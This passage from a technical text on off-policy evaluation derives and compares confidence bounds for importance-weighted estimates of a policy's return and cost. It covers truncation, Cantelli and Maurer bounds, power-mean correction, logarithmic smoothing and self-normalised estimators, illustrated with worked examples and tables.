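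$$J_R(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_i Y_i - \sqrt{\frac{2V_Y\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $V_Y$ is the sample variance of the capped values. The cap has taken the place of $W_{\max}$, which the user no longer needs to know.

With several behaviour policies, each episode can have its own cap $c_i$. The proof then divides each $Y_i$ by its cap, so all the values again lie between 0 and 1, and episodes with high caps count for less. The expected average of the rescaled values is at most $J_R(\pi)$ times the average of $1/c_i$, and dividing by the average of $1/c_i$ gives the bound.

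A low cap discards much of the return, while a high one makes the last term larger. To choose a cap, Thomas and colleagues set aside 1/20 of the log. They use its mean and variance to predict the lower bound that each cap would give on the other 19/20, then apply the cap with the highest predicted bound to those episodes. They split the log because the theorem requires a fixed cap. A user who tried many caps on the same episodes and kept the highest bound would tend to pick one that was too high by chance. With the split, an inaccurate prediction can loosen the bound but leaves it valid. Thomas and colleagues call this method ad hoc and suggest that a better one might also decide how much data to set aside.

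*New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (Liang, Jiang and Fu, 2025) studies how a cap on the weights should depend on the size of the log, $n$. For outcomes between 0 and 1, a cap of $c$ lowers the expected estimate by at most $d_2/c$. A higher cap reduces this bias but widens the range of the weighted outcomes. If $d_2$ is finite, the cap that minimises the paper's bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

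They also show how much capping the weights helps when the user knows only that $d_2$ is finite. Without a cap, the general guarantee requires a number of episodes proportional to $1/\delta$, so reducing the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.001 takes 50 times as many episodes. With a suitable cap, it takes about twice as many. Liang and colleagues construct cases in which the uncapped estimator converges at the slower rate, so a better proof could not remove the difference.

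### Two tests of the truncation bound

Thomas and colleagues first tried the bound on mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with episodes shortened to 20 time steps. The target policy was a step away from a suboptimal behaviour policy, in a direction meant to improve it. From 100,000 episodes, the ordinary estimate of the target policy's return was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the log was about 316, while the largest possible was over a billion.

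| Bound | What determines the range | 95% lower bound on return |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | A cap, with a best value of about 100 | 0.154 |
| Anderson | The largest value in the log, about 316 | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | The largest possible value, over a billion | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | The largest possible value, over a billion | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds are negative, which makes them useless even with 100,000 episodes, because a return cannot be negative. Anderson's bound replaces about 430 of the largest products with zero. Its value is 0.055, so these episodes supplied about 71% of the estimate. The truncation bound keeps most of their contribution, and with a cap of 100 its range term is only about 0.009.

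This was a single log, so it shows how tight the bounds can be but not how often they fail. The theorem provides the guarantee against failure.

For the second test, Thomas and colleagues used their advertising simulator, which Adobe had fitted to data from a Fortune 50 company's website. The policy chose between two classes of advertisement using 31 facts about the visitor. Clicks were rare, so most episodes had a return of zero. They ran each policy for a million episodes and found that the behaviour policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per episode and the target policy about 0.086.

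With 2 million logged episodes, the truncation bound was 0.077, just enough to show with 95% confidence that the target policy was better. The company's site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so a log of that size was realistic. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22 with logs of up to 20 million episodes. Thomas and colleagues concede that a guaranteed improvement this small might not justify the cost of switching policies. Another 3 million episodes raised the truncation bound to 0.0803. The true improvement was about 12%, so showing that the target policy was better at all took far less data than showing most of the improvement.

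### Why capping is unsafe for a cost, and how to repair it

Capping a weighted cost also lowers its mean, so an upper bound on the capped mean can fall below the true expected cost. In the rare-action example, the true expected cost is 0.5. The harmful action A appears once in 1,000 logged decisions on average, so with a cap of 10 it contributes only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 to the capped mean. As the log grows, an upper bound on the capped mean approaches 0.01, and a policy that causes harm half the time passes the test.

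The repair is to bound safety instead of cost. Let $S = 1 - C$, which also lies between 0 and 1. If $L$ is a valid lower bound on the expected safety of the target policy, then

$$J_C(\pi) = 1 - J_S(\pi) \le 1 - L.$$

The user computes $L$ by capping the products $W_i(1 - C_i)$, and any safety the cap removes raises the upper bound on cost. *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (2022) likewise uses a lower bound for non-negative variables to get both a lower and an upper bound on a policy's expected reward.

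Before any capping, the repaired estimate of the cost is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i W_i(1 - C_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i W_i C_i + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i W_i\right).$$

The last bracket is the amount by which the average weight falls short of 1, which was the only warning sign in the log without any As. The repair adds this shortfall to the estimated cost. In that log of 1,000 decisions, the weighted costs are all zero and the weights average 0.5005, so the repaired estimate is 0.4995. With a cap of 1, the margin is 0.009 and the upper bound is 0.508. The fixed-weight formula gave 0.039 for the same log.

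The repaired bound doesn't need the support condition either. It gives an unlogged action a safety of zero, so in the earlier example with action C, the repaired estimate converges to 0.37, the same value we get by filling in the worst case by hand.

Bounding the cost through the products $W_i(1 - C_i)$ gives a larger variance when the target policy is safe. Most costs are then close to 0, so these products vary almost as much as the weights, while the products $W_i C_i$ vary little. If the user knows $W_{\max}$ and it is small, bounding the cost directly may be better.

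The next table compares three valid upper bounds for logs of 2,000 episodes at $\delta = 0.05$. Each decision is the two-action choice with a largest ratio of 2.5. Harm occurs in 10% of episodes whatever the actions, and the sample means and variances equal their expected values. The truncation bound uses the best cap for each case.

| Decisions per episode | $W_{\max}$ | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Truncation of $W(1-C)$ |
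|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 0.53 | 0.204 | 0.262 |
| 10 | 9,537 | 261 | 41 | 0.53 |

With a budget of 0.25, the policy can be accepted using any of the three bounds when each episode has one decision, only empirical Bernstein when it has three, and none of them when it has ten. With ten decisions, only the truncation bound is below 1, and it is still far above the true cost of 0.10. The user may choose a bound using a calculation like this, but only before seeing the outcomes.

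### Bounds that adapt without a fixed cap

Later methods replace the single cap with calculations that adjust as the data arrive. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give exact bounds for single-decision problems that hold even when the largest weight is unknown or does not exist. The width of these bounds depends on the observed variance and can shrink to zero if the weighted rewards have a finite second moment. The bounds are confidence sequences, which hold at every sample size simultaneously, so a user can check the result after each episode and stop as soon as it is conclusive. An ordinary confidence bound loses its guarantee when used this way. The behaviour policy may also change during data collection in response to earlier results.

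*A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* reports a simulation with weights that had a second moment of 10 and a largest possible value of 190. When that largest weight first appeared, after about 100 examples, the lower bound from an empirical Bernstein method dropped visibly, but the bound from the new method did not. In a second simulation, the weights had infinite variance. The empirical Bernstein interval is not guaranteed to ever narrow in that case, but the new method still converged.

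### The t-test and the bootstrap

All the bounds so far hold for any sample size, which makes them cautious. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compares the truncation bound with two approximate methods. Student's t-test treats the average of the products as normally distributed and, at $\delta = 0.05$ in a large sample, subtracts about 1.64 standard errors from it. The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average by drawing 2,000 new samples from the logged products with replacement and averaging each one. It takes roughly the fifth percentile of those averages as the lower bound. The paper uses the BCa version of the bootstrap, which also corrects for bias and skewness.

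To measure the error rates, they drew samples from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100 and computed a 95% lower bound on the mean from each sample. They repeated this 100,000 times for sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. The truncation bound never exceeded the true mean. The t-test bound exceeded it less than 5% of the time in small samples and close to 5% in large ones, while the bootstrap bound exceeded it around 5% of the time at all sample sizes. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test with a million trials and samples as small as 5, and found that the bootstrap's error rate was above 5%, though close to it for most sample sizes.

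Thomas and colleagues chose this distribution because its upper tail resembles that of importance-weighted returns, but the resemblance is weak. The largest of 100,000 draws from it would typically be about 7 times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return in the mountain-car log of the same size was about 1,650 times the mean. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the approximate methods behave when a few weights dominate.

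It also covers only lower bounds. A log that happens to miss the large weights has both a low average and a low sample variance. The low average makes a lower bound on return less likely to exceed the true value, but both errors reduce an upper bound on cost, which can then fall below the true value. In the rare-action log without any As, every weighted cost is zero, so the standard error is zero and every bootstrap sample averages zero. Both methods then give an upper bound of 0 on a true cost of 0.5, which happens in 37% of logs.

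Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, ran into a version of this problem in preliminary experiments, where bootstrap bounds on unscaled returns were overconfident. They therefore rescaled all returns to lie between 0 and 1. They explain that most weights are close to zero, which pulls the estimate towards zero. A low estimate is cautious for a return but not for a cost, so the approximate methods should also use $W(1-C)$ in place of $WC$.

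In their main experiments, Hanna and colleagues computed bootstrap bounds from 400 logs of each size on mountain car and 100 on a navigation task with cliffs. The error rates roughly matched the allowed 5%, but could exceed it when a log held only two episodes. A hundred logs give only a rough check, since a method with a true error rate of 5% could easily fail on as few as 1 or as many as 9 of them.

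The approximate methods can nevertheless change the decision. In the three-decision example above, the t-test applied to $W(1-C)$ gives an upper bound of about 0.16, well within the budget of 0.25, whereas the truncation bound of 0.262 slightly exceeds it. Hanna and colleagues recommend exact bounds where safety must be guaranteed and enough data are available. With less data, a user who accepts the t-test bound is assuming that the log already contains the weights that most affect the estimate.

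## Bounding the estimates with the second moment of the weights

The largest possible weight grows much faster than the second moment $d_2$. For an episode of ten of the earlier two-action decisions, $W_{\max}$ is 9,537 and $d_2$ is only 87. With normally distributed doses, if the target policy's mean is half a standard deviation higher and its variance is 1.9 times as large, the weights have no upper limit, but $d_2$ is about 28. If the margin depended only on $d_2$, the population effective sample size, $n/d_2$, could replace $n$. Whether this works depends on the direction of the error.

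### The variance bound and Cantelli's inequality

For outcomes between 0 and 1, the variance of the ordinary estimator satisfies

$$\text{Var}(\hat J) = \frac{1}{n}\text{Var}_b(WG) \le \frac{1}{n}\mathbb{E}_b[W^2G^2] \le \frac{d_2}{n}.$$

In their 2018 paper, Metelli and colleagues turn this into a confidence bound with Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's. Let $X$ have variance $v$. For any $t > 0$ and $u \ge 0$, Markov's inequality applied to a square gives

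$$\Pr(X - \mathbb{E}[X] \ge t) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[(X - \mathbb{E}[X] + u)^2]}{(t+u)^2} = \frac{v + u^2}{(t+u)^2}.$$

The best choice is $u = v/t$, which reduces the right-hand side to $v/(v + t^2)$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and using $v \le d_2/n$, we find that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_R(\pi) \ge \hat J_R(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)\,d_2}{\delta\, n}}.$$

Adding the same margin to an estimated cost gives an upper bound. For 2,000 single two-action decisions at $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.12, which is wider than the 0.068 from Hoeffding's inequality. For 2,000 episodes of ten decisions, the margin is 0.91, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 261.

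Cantelli's inequality gives a loose bound when $\delta$ is small. Its factor $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ is 4.4 at $\delta = 0.05$ and 31.6 at $\delta = 0.001$. An exponential bound would instead have a factor of $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is 2.4 and 3.7 at these values. Cutting the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.001 without widening the bound therefore takes 53 times as many episodes with Cantelli's inequality, but only 2.3 times as many with an exponential bound.

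### The best possible rate

Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, asked how well any estimator could do. They proved that, for some pair of policies and some outcomes between −1 and 1, every estimator errs with probability at least $\delta$ by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{6n}},$$

provided that $\delta < 1/4$, $d_2 \ge 3$ and $n \ge \ln(1/\delta)$. So no method can avoid the dependence on $d_2$ in general.

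The proof uses a rare action that the log may not contain. Suppose the behaviour policy takes action A with probability 0.0023 and the target policy takes it half the time. About 10% of logs with 1,000 decisions contain no A. The other action, B, always costs 0. A always costs 1 in one environment and 0 in another, so the target policy's expected cost is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. A log without A is identical in both environments, so any estimate computed from it is wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one of them. The chance of such an error is therefore at least 5% in at least one environment.

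The same example also shows a limit on confidence bounds. Since 10% of logs contain no A, a valid 95% upper bound on cost must be at least 0.5 for such a log, even if A is harmless. A smaller upper bound requires information about A that the log doesn't contain.

In general, if the behaviour policy takes A with probability $q$ and the target policy takes it with probability $p$, then $d_2$ is roughly $p^2/q$. A log of $n$ samples contains no A with probability $2\delta$ when $q$ is about $\ln(1/2\delta)/n$. The unavoidable error is proportional to $p$, which is about $\sqrt{q\,d_2}$. Substituting for $q$ gives the rate in the theorem.

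### How the usual estimators miss this rate

The ordinary estimator matches the best possible mean squared error, which is of order $d_2/n$, up to a constant. Its large errors are nevertheless too frequent. Metelli and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that for some policies and outcomes the ordinary estimator errs by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_2 - 1}{e\,\delta\, n}}$$

with probability at least $\delta$, for $\delta < 1/e$ and a large enough log. This has the same dependence on $\delta$ as Cantelli's margin, so a better proof could improve that margin only by a constant factor.

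These errors occur when a very rare action enters the log. Suppose the behaviour policy takes A once in a million decisions and the target policy takes it once in 100. Then A has a weight of 10,000 and $d_2$ is about 101. Let A cost 1 and B cost 0, so the true expected cost is 0.01. If each log has 1,000 decisions, about one log in 1,000 contains an A, and the estimated cost from such a log is 10. The error of 9.99 is far larger than the 1.18 that an exponential bound would allow at $\delta = 0.001$. Cantelli's margin is 10.04, slightly larger than the error.

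Normalising the weights does not help. The 2025 paper proves the same rate for the self-normalised estimator, with half the constant, once the log has at least $(d_2-1)/\delta$ episodes. A self-normalised estimate cannot leave the range of the outcomes, so its errors never reach 9.99. They can still be too large for the stated confidence, and they can make a cost look dangerously low.

For example, suppose the behaviour policy takes A once in 100 million decisions and the target policy takes it once in 1,000. This time A is harmless and B costs 0.4, so the true expected cost is just under 0.40. If each log contains 100,000 decisions, about one log in 1,000 includes an A. In such a log, that single decision has half the total weight, and the self-normalised estimate falls to 0.20. The ordinary estimate remains at 0.40, because A adds nothing to the sum of weighted costs.

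### A one-sided bound on cost

The contrast between these examples leads to a much better bound for safety. Weights and costs are never negative, so a very large weight can only raise the ordinary estimate of a cost. The heavy tail therefore produces overestimates, which err on the side of caution. Underestimates are the dangerous error, and an exponential bound holds for them.

The inequality comes from Maurer (2003), in *A Bound on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Non-Negative Random Variables*. Its proof starts from the fact that, for $x \ge 0$,

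$$\exp(-x) \le 1 - x + \frac{x^2}{2}.$$

Both sides equal 1 at $x = 0$, and the slope of the left side, $-\exp(-x)$, is never more than the slope of the right side, $-1 + x$. Now let $X = WC$ be the product of weight and cost for one episode. Under the support condition its expectation is $J_C$, and its expected square is at most $d_2$. For any $\beta > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\exp(-\beta X)] \le 1 - \beta J_C + \frac{\beta^2 d_2}{2} \le \exp\left(-\beta J_C + \frac{\beta^2 d_2}{2}\right),$$

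where the last step uses $1 + y \le \exp(y)$. Multiplying over $n$ independent episodes and applying Markov's inequality, as in Hoeffding's proof, we get

$$\Pr(J_C - \hat J_C \ge t) \le \exp\left(-n\beta t + \frac{n\beta^2 d_2}{2}\right).$$

The best $\beta$ is $t/d_2$, which makes the right-hand side $\exp(-nt^2/(2d_2))$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_C(\pi) \le \hat J_C(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

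This is twice the fixed-weight Hoeffding margin, with the population effective sample size in place of the observed one. The bound requires no limit on the weights, because $\exp(-\beta X)$ lies between 0 and 1 however large $X$ is. To bound an overestimate, the proof would need the expectation of $\exp(\beta X)$, which a few very large weights can make very large or infinite.

In the example that gave an estimated cost of 10, the other 99.9% of logs underestimate the cost by only 0.01. The one-sided bound therefore doesn't contradict the negative results. The construction in the 2025 paper uses outcomes of both signs, so one heavily weighted episode can raise or lower the estimate. If the user first shifts the outcomes to lie between 0 and 1, the lowest outcome becomes 0, and an episode with that outcome contributes nothing whatever its weight.

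The bound does not extend to the self-normalised estimator. This estimator underestimates the cost by at least $\varepsilon$ when the sum of $W_i(C_i - J_C + \varepsilon)$ is at most zero, and terms with costs below $J_C - \varepsilon$ are negative. A single heavily weighted harmless episode can therefore make the sum negative, as it did when the estimate fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

In the original rare-action example, $d_2$ is 250. With 1,000 decisions and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 1.22, so this bound never accepts the policy. A margin of 0.1 requires about 150,000 decisions, or a population effective sample size of 600.

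A lower bound on return follows by treating $1 - R$ as a cost:

$$J_R(\pi) \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i W_i(1 - R_i) - \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The estimate on the right equals $\hat J_R$ plus 1 minus the average weight. In the five-episode log, the weights averaged 1.4, so this correction lowers the impossible estimate of 1.13 to 0.73. Cantelli's inequality is needed only to bound the products $W_iR_i$ directly, since a few large weights can make their average far too high.

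Both bounds need the support condition, unlike the bounds that cap $WR$ or $W(1-C)$. A user who calculates $d_2$ from the two policies will notice a missing action, because dividing by zero makes $d_2$ infinite, but a user who estimates $d_2$ from the log won't notice it.

### Refinements of the one-sided bound

The log may come from several behaviour policies, because Maurer's inequality does not require identically distributed variables. The user can then replace $d_2$ with the average of the episodes' second moments. The behaviour policy may also change in response to earlier episodes, provided that the second moment always stays below a limit fixed in advance, because the key step of the proof also holds for conditional expectations.

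Maurer shows that Bernstein's inequality gives a narrower margin when the variables have the same expectation. This applies to the products $W_iC_i$, which all have expectation $J_C$ even when they come from different behaviour policies. Bernstein's inequality in effect subtracts less than 1 from the second moment, which matters when $d_2$ is 1.5 but not when the policies differ so much that $d_2$ is 250.

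A low cost offers a larger improvement. The proof needs only $\mathbb{E}[(WC)^2]$, and replacing this with $d_2$ allows for the possibility that every episode has a cost of 1. If the user knows the largest possible weight, then $\mathbb{E}[(WC)^2] \le W_{\max}J_C$, and the margin depends on the unknown cost itself. Solving for $J_C$ gives

$$J_C \le \hat J_C + k + \sqrt{2k\hat J_C + k^2}, \qquad k = \frac{W_{\max}\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

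If the log contains no harm, this upper bound is $2k$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. With $W_{\max} = 2.5$ and 2,000 episodes, it is 0.0075.

### The power-mean correction

Changing the weights can give an exponential bound in both directions. The 2025 paper by Metelli and colleagues replaces each weight with a power mean of the weight and 1. The version they use in most of their experiments is the harmonic mean,

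$$W_\lambda = \frac{W}{1 - \lambda + \lambda W}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The correction leaves a weight of 1 unchanged, and no corrected weight exceeds $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a weight of 500 becomes 83 and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.5025. If the two policies agree, every weight is 1, so the correction introduces no bias. Some of the alternatives that the paper compares do introduce bias in this case.

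The correction changes the expected estimate by at most $\lambda d_2$, and the variance stays below $d_2/n$. Bernstein's inequality then bounds the error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{3\lambda n} + \lambda d_2.$$

Increasing $\lambda$ reduces the middle term and increases the last. The choice $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(d_2 n)}$ makes the total

$$\frac{7}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

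which matches the best possible rate up to a constant. The constant matters at ordinary confidence levels. At $\delta = 0.05$ the factor multiplying $\sqrt{d_2/n}$ is 5.7, so Cantelli's 4.4 is better, and the corrected weights give the narrower guarantee only when $\delta$ is below about 0.024. At $\delta = 0.001$ the factors are 8.7 and 31.6.

The correction makes an upper bound on cost worse. The ordinary estimator already has the right rate for this bound, with a constant of 1 instead of 7/3. Shrinking the large weights also makes harmful rare actions count for less. In the rare-action example with 1,000 decisions, the recommended $\lambda$ reduces A's weight from 500 to 145, which lowers the expected estimate of the cost from 0.5 to 0.145.

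The recommended $\lambda$ depends on $d_2$. When $d_2$ is unknown, the 2025 paper chooses $\lambda$ from the data by solving an equation that contains the corrected weights. The constant in the guarantee then doubles, the failure probability can be as high as $4\delta$, and the third moment of the weights must be finite. Metelli and colleagues do not know whether this last condition is necessary or comes from their method of proof. The log must also be very long, because with the setting they suggest, the required number of episodes grows with the seventh power of $d_2$. For $d_2 = 10$, that is ten million episodes, ignoring constant factors.

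They tested the correction by using draws from a standard normal distribution to estimate the mean of $100\cos(2\pi y)$ under a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1.9. With 1,000 draws, the average absolute error over 60 runs was 5.8 for the ordinary estimator, 5.1 for the self-normalised one and 4.2 for truncated weights. For corrected weights, it was 3.5 with the theoretical $\lambda$ and 2.1 with the $\lambda$ chosen from the data, which tended to be larger than the theoretical value.

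This test favours strong corrections because the cosine oscillates so quickly that its mean is nearly zero under both distributions. Even setting every weight to 1 would introduce almost no bias. In tests on 11 classification datasets, where the policies had different values, the corrected estimator performed much like the self-normalised one.

### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, give a bound that requires neither $d_2$ nor the largest possible weight. They write outcomes as negative rewards. For a return between 0 and 1, their estimator is

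$$\hat J_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(1 + \lambda W_iR_i),$$

with a $\lambda > 0$ that the user fixes in advance. It leaves small products almost unchanged and lets large ones grow only logarithmically.

A short argument gives the confidence bound. Each factor $1 + \lambda W_iR_i$ has expectation at most $1 + \lambda J_R$, so the product of the $n$ factors has expectation at most $(1 + \lambda J_R)^n$. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds this value divided by $\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms and solving for $J_R$ gives

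$$J_R(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\exp\left(\lambda \hat J_\lambda - \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right) - 1\right]$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Sakhi and colleagues present the result for single decisions, but the argument works equally well for whole-episode weights. It does not need the support condition either.

To bound a cost, the user applies the formula to $1 - C$ and subtracts the result from 1, as with truncation. In the rare-action log without any As, $\lambda = 1$ gives an upper bound of 0.504 on a true cost of 0.5. The one-sided bound on $WC$ was far too wide here because A has both a large weight and a high cost. The product $W(1-C)$ is zero for A and about 0.5 for everything else.

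The next table uses the best $\lambda$ for each row and the same set-up as the earlier comparison of valid bounds, where the true cost is 0.10.

| Decisions per episode | $d_2$ | Cantelli | One-sided, using $d_2$ | One-sided, using $W_{\max}$ | Logarithmic smoothing of $W(1-C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.222 | 0.168 | 0.131 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 3.81 | 0.290 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 1.01 | 0.61 | 29 | 0.34 |

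With a budget of 0.25, every bound except Cantelli's would let the user accept the policy for three decisions. None would for ten decisions, but logarithmic smoothing comes closest at 0.34, well below the 0.53 from truncation. A poor choice of $\lambda$ makes the bound wider but still valid.

With a $\lambda$ tuned to the second moment of the products, Sakhi and colleagues also prove that the smoothed estimate errs in either direction by at most

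$$2\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_b[W^2R^2]\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This is the same rate as for the power-mean correction, with a smaller constant.

### Bounds when the second moment is infinite

If the target policy's doses have more than twice the variance of the behaviour policy's, $d_2$ is infinite and the margins based on it do not apply. Estimation can still succeed, but more slowly. The lower bound in the 2025 paper also covers weights with a finite moment of order $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, for which the best possible error shrinks like $n^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 1.5$, halving the error takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times as many when $d_2$ is finite.

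Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, replace the second moment with a quantity that is always finite. They study how many draws one needs to estimate the normalising constant of a distribution, and they apply the results to importance sampling. Their measure, integrated coverage, is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\min(W, M)],$$

the average weight under the target policy after capping it at $M$. As $M$ grows, this rises to $d_2$. To achieve a relative error of $\varepsilon$, choose $M$ so that the capped average divided by $M$ is at most $\varepsilon/4$. A number of draws proportional to $M\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ is then enough, and Block and Shetty prove that the dependence on $M$ and $\varepsilon$ cannot be improved in general. When $d_2$ is finite, $M$ can be $4d_2/\varepsilon$, which gives the familiar $d_2\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.

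Their estimator is a median of means. It divides the log into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages, so a single very large weight can distort only one group's average. For the plain average, the number of draws their guarantee requires again grows with a power of $1/\delta$.

Block and Shetty also express the requirement through divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are. If only the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the weight under the target policy) is finite, the number of draws needed can grow exponentially in that divergence divided by $\varepsilon$. A limit on total variation distance does not guarantee that any finite number of draws is enough, because it allows the target policy to take actions that the behaviour policy never takes.

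One of their results has the same asymmetry as the one-sided bound on cost. It uses a high quantile of the weights instead of their average, and can rule out a serious underestimate with far fewer draws. If no weight exceeds 5, the number of draws needed is proportional to $5/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. But the estimate may then be up to five times too high, so a test based on it would reject many safe policies. The theorems also leave their constants unspecified, so they show how the required log grows but do not give a margin that a user could compute.

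### A bound for the self-normalised estimator

The self-normalised estimator lacks the one-sided protection, so it needs a separate bound. Kuzborskij and colleagues prove one for single decisions by splitting the error into context noise, bias and concentration.

Context noise arises because the logged contexts are only a sample. If the target policy's expected reward in each context lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds this part of the error by $\sqrt{x/(2n)}$, where the whole bound fails with probability $2\exp(-x)$. For a 95% bound, $x$ is 3.69.

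The bias comes from dividing by a random sum of weights. Kuzborskij and colleagues control it by multiplying the estimate by a factor $B$ of at most 1, where

$$B = \min\left(1,\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n}{\min_k \sum_{j\ne k}W_j}\,\Big|\,\text{contexts}\right]^{-1}\right).$$

This factor is almost exactly 1 when the policies agree and falls as they move apart.

Concentration is the remaining variation of the estimate around its own expectation. To measure it, imagine redrawing the action in one logged context. For rewards between 0 and 1, the estimate can change by at most the old normalised weight of that decision plus the new one. Squaring these sums, averaging over the redrawn actions and adding over all decisions gives a variance proxy $V$. If $U$ is the expectation of $V$ given the contexts, the concentration error is at most

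$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{2(V + U)\left(x + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + V/U)\right)},$$

and the complete bound on the expected return is

$$J_R(\pi) \ge B\,\max(\tilde J_R - \varepsilon,\, 0) - \sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}}.$$

The proxy resembles the sum of squared weights, but it also includes weights that could have appeared in the log but did not. The user computes it by simulating new actions from the behaviour policy in the logged contexts. This requires action probabilities under both policies but no new rewards. In the rare-action example, the simulated logs usually contain an A even when the real log does not. The resulting $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1, so the lower bound on expected safety is uninformative, as it should be.

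The bound is wide when the policies are similar. If they are identical and $n$ is 2,000, $V$ and $U$ both equal $4/n$ and the total margin is about 0.21, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.027 for the same plain average. As printed, the accompanying algorithm squares each normalised weight without first adding the redrawn weight. That would make $V$ and $U$ a quarter as large here, so the published experiments may show narrower bounds than the theorem supports.

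The theorem assumes one-hot rewards: in each context, exactly one action has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. This suits classification, where one label is correct, but not insulin dosing. The assumption seems stronger than the bound requires. Removing a decision's own weight from the denominator can only increase its term, and the remaining weights are independent of that decision given the contexts, so the inequality for the bias holds for any reward between 0 and 1.

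Kuzborskij and colleagues tested the bound on a synthetic problem with 10,000 decisions and an observed effective sample size of 655. In 100 repetitions, the lower bound never exceeded the true value, and it was considerably tighter than three competing finite-sample bounds for failure probabilities up to 0.1. Empirical likelihood, an approximate method, came closer to the true value on average but failed too often when the permitted failure probability was small.

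In a second synthetic test, each method used its lower bound or estimate to choose among three policies, one of them ideal. With 5,000 decisions, the average reward was 1.00 for the new bound, 0.84 for empirical likelihood, and 0.71 for a bound based on slightly reduced weights. A Chebyshev-type bound was too wide to select any policy, even with 20,000 decisions. It could select a policy on only one of eight real datasets, whereas the new bound achieved average rewards of 0.90 or 0.91 on all eight.

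Later bounds are much narrower. Sakhi and colleagues compared several on the kropt classification dataset, measuring the gap between the bound and the true value as a fraction of the true value. With 256 decisions, the gap was 100% for the bound of Kuzborskij and colleagues and 36% for logarithmic smoothing. With 16,384 decisions, the gaps were 26% and 3.5%. The rewards were noisy and therefore not one-hot, so the original theorem does not formally cover this test.

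### Obtaining the second moment

For a single decision with known policies, the user can calculate the second moment in each logged context by adding over all actions, including those the log does not contain:

$$D(x) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a \mid x)^2}{b(a \mid x)}.$$

In the rare-action example, this gives 250 for every log. When contexts vary, the average of $D(x)$ over the log, $\bar D$, is only an estimate of $d_2$, and a few rare contexts could make $d_2$ much larger than $\bar D$.

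The user can avoid this difficulty by separating out the context noise, as Kuzborskij and colleagues do. Given the logged contexts, the products $W_iC_i$ are independent, and the average of their second moments is at most $\bar D$. The one-sided inequality therefore applies with $\bar D$ itself, and Hoeffding's inequality covers the contexts. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_C(\pi) \le \hat J_C(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{2\bar D\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

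For 2,000 two-action decisions the total margin is 0.106, compared with 0.068 when the user knows $d_2$ exactly.

Summing over all actions is impossible when an action is a language model's whole answer. Since $d_2 = \mathbb{E}_\pi[W]$, the user can instead estimate $d_2$ by drawing answers from the target policy, without showing them to anyone, and averaging their weights. This finds the actions that contribute most to $d_2$ much sooner than drawing from the behaviour policy. In the rare-action example, half the draws would be As. The average is still only an estimate and can miss answers that are rare under both policies.

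For longer episodes, the second moment also depends on how the environment responds, which the user usually does not know. One upper bound is the largest per-step second moment in any situation, raised to the power of the number of steps. Metelli and colleagues (2018) call this bound extremely conservative, and the largest per-step value is also hard to compute. If the per-step second moment is 1.01 in nearly every situation but 1.5 in a rare one, the bound for 50 steps is about 640 million, even if the true $d_2$ is below 2.

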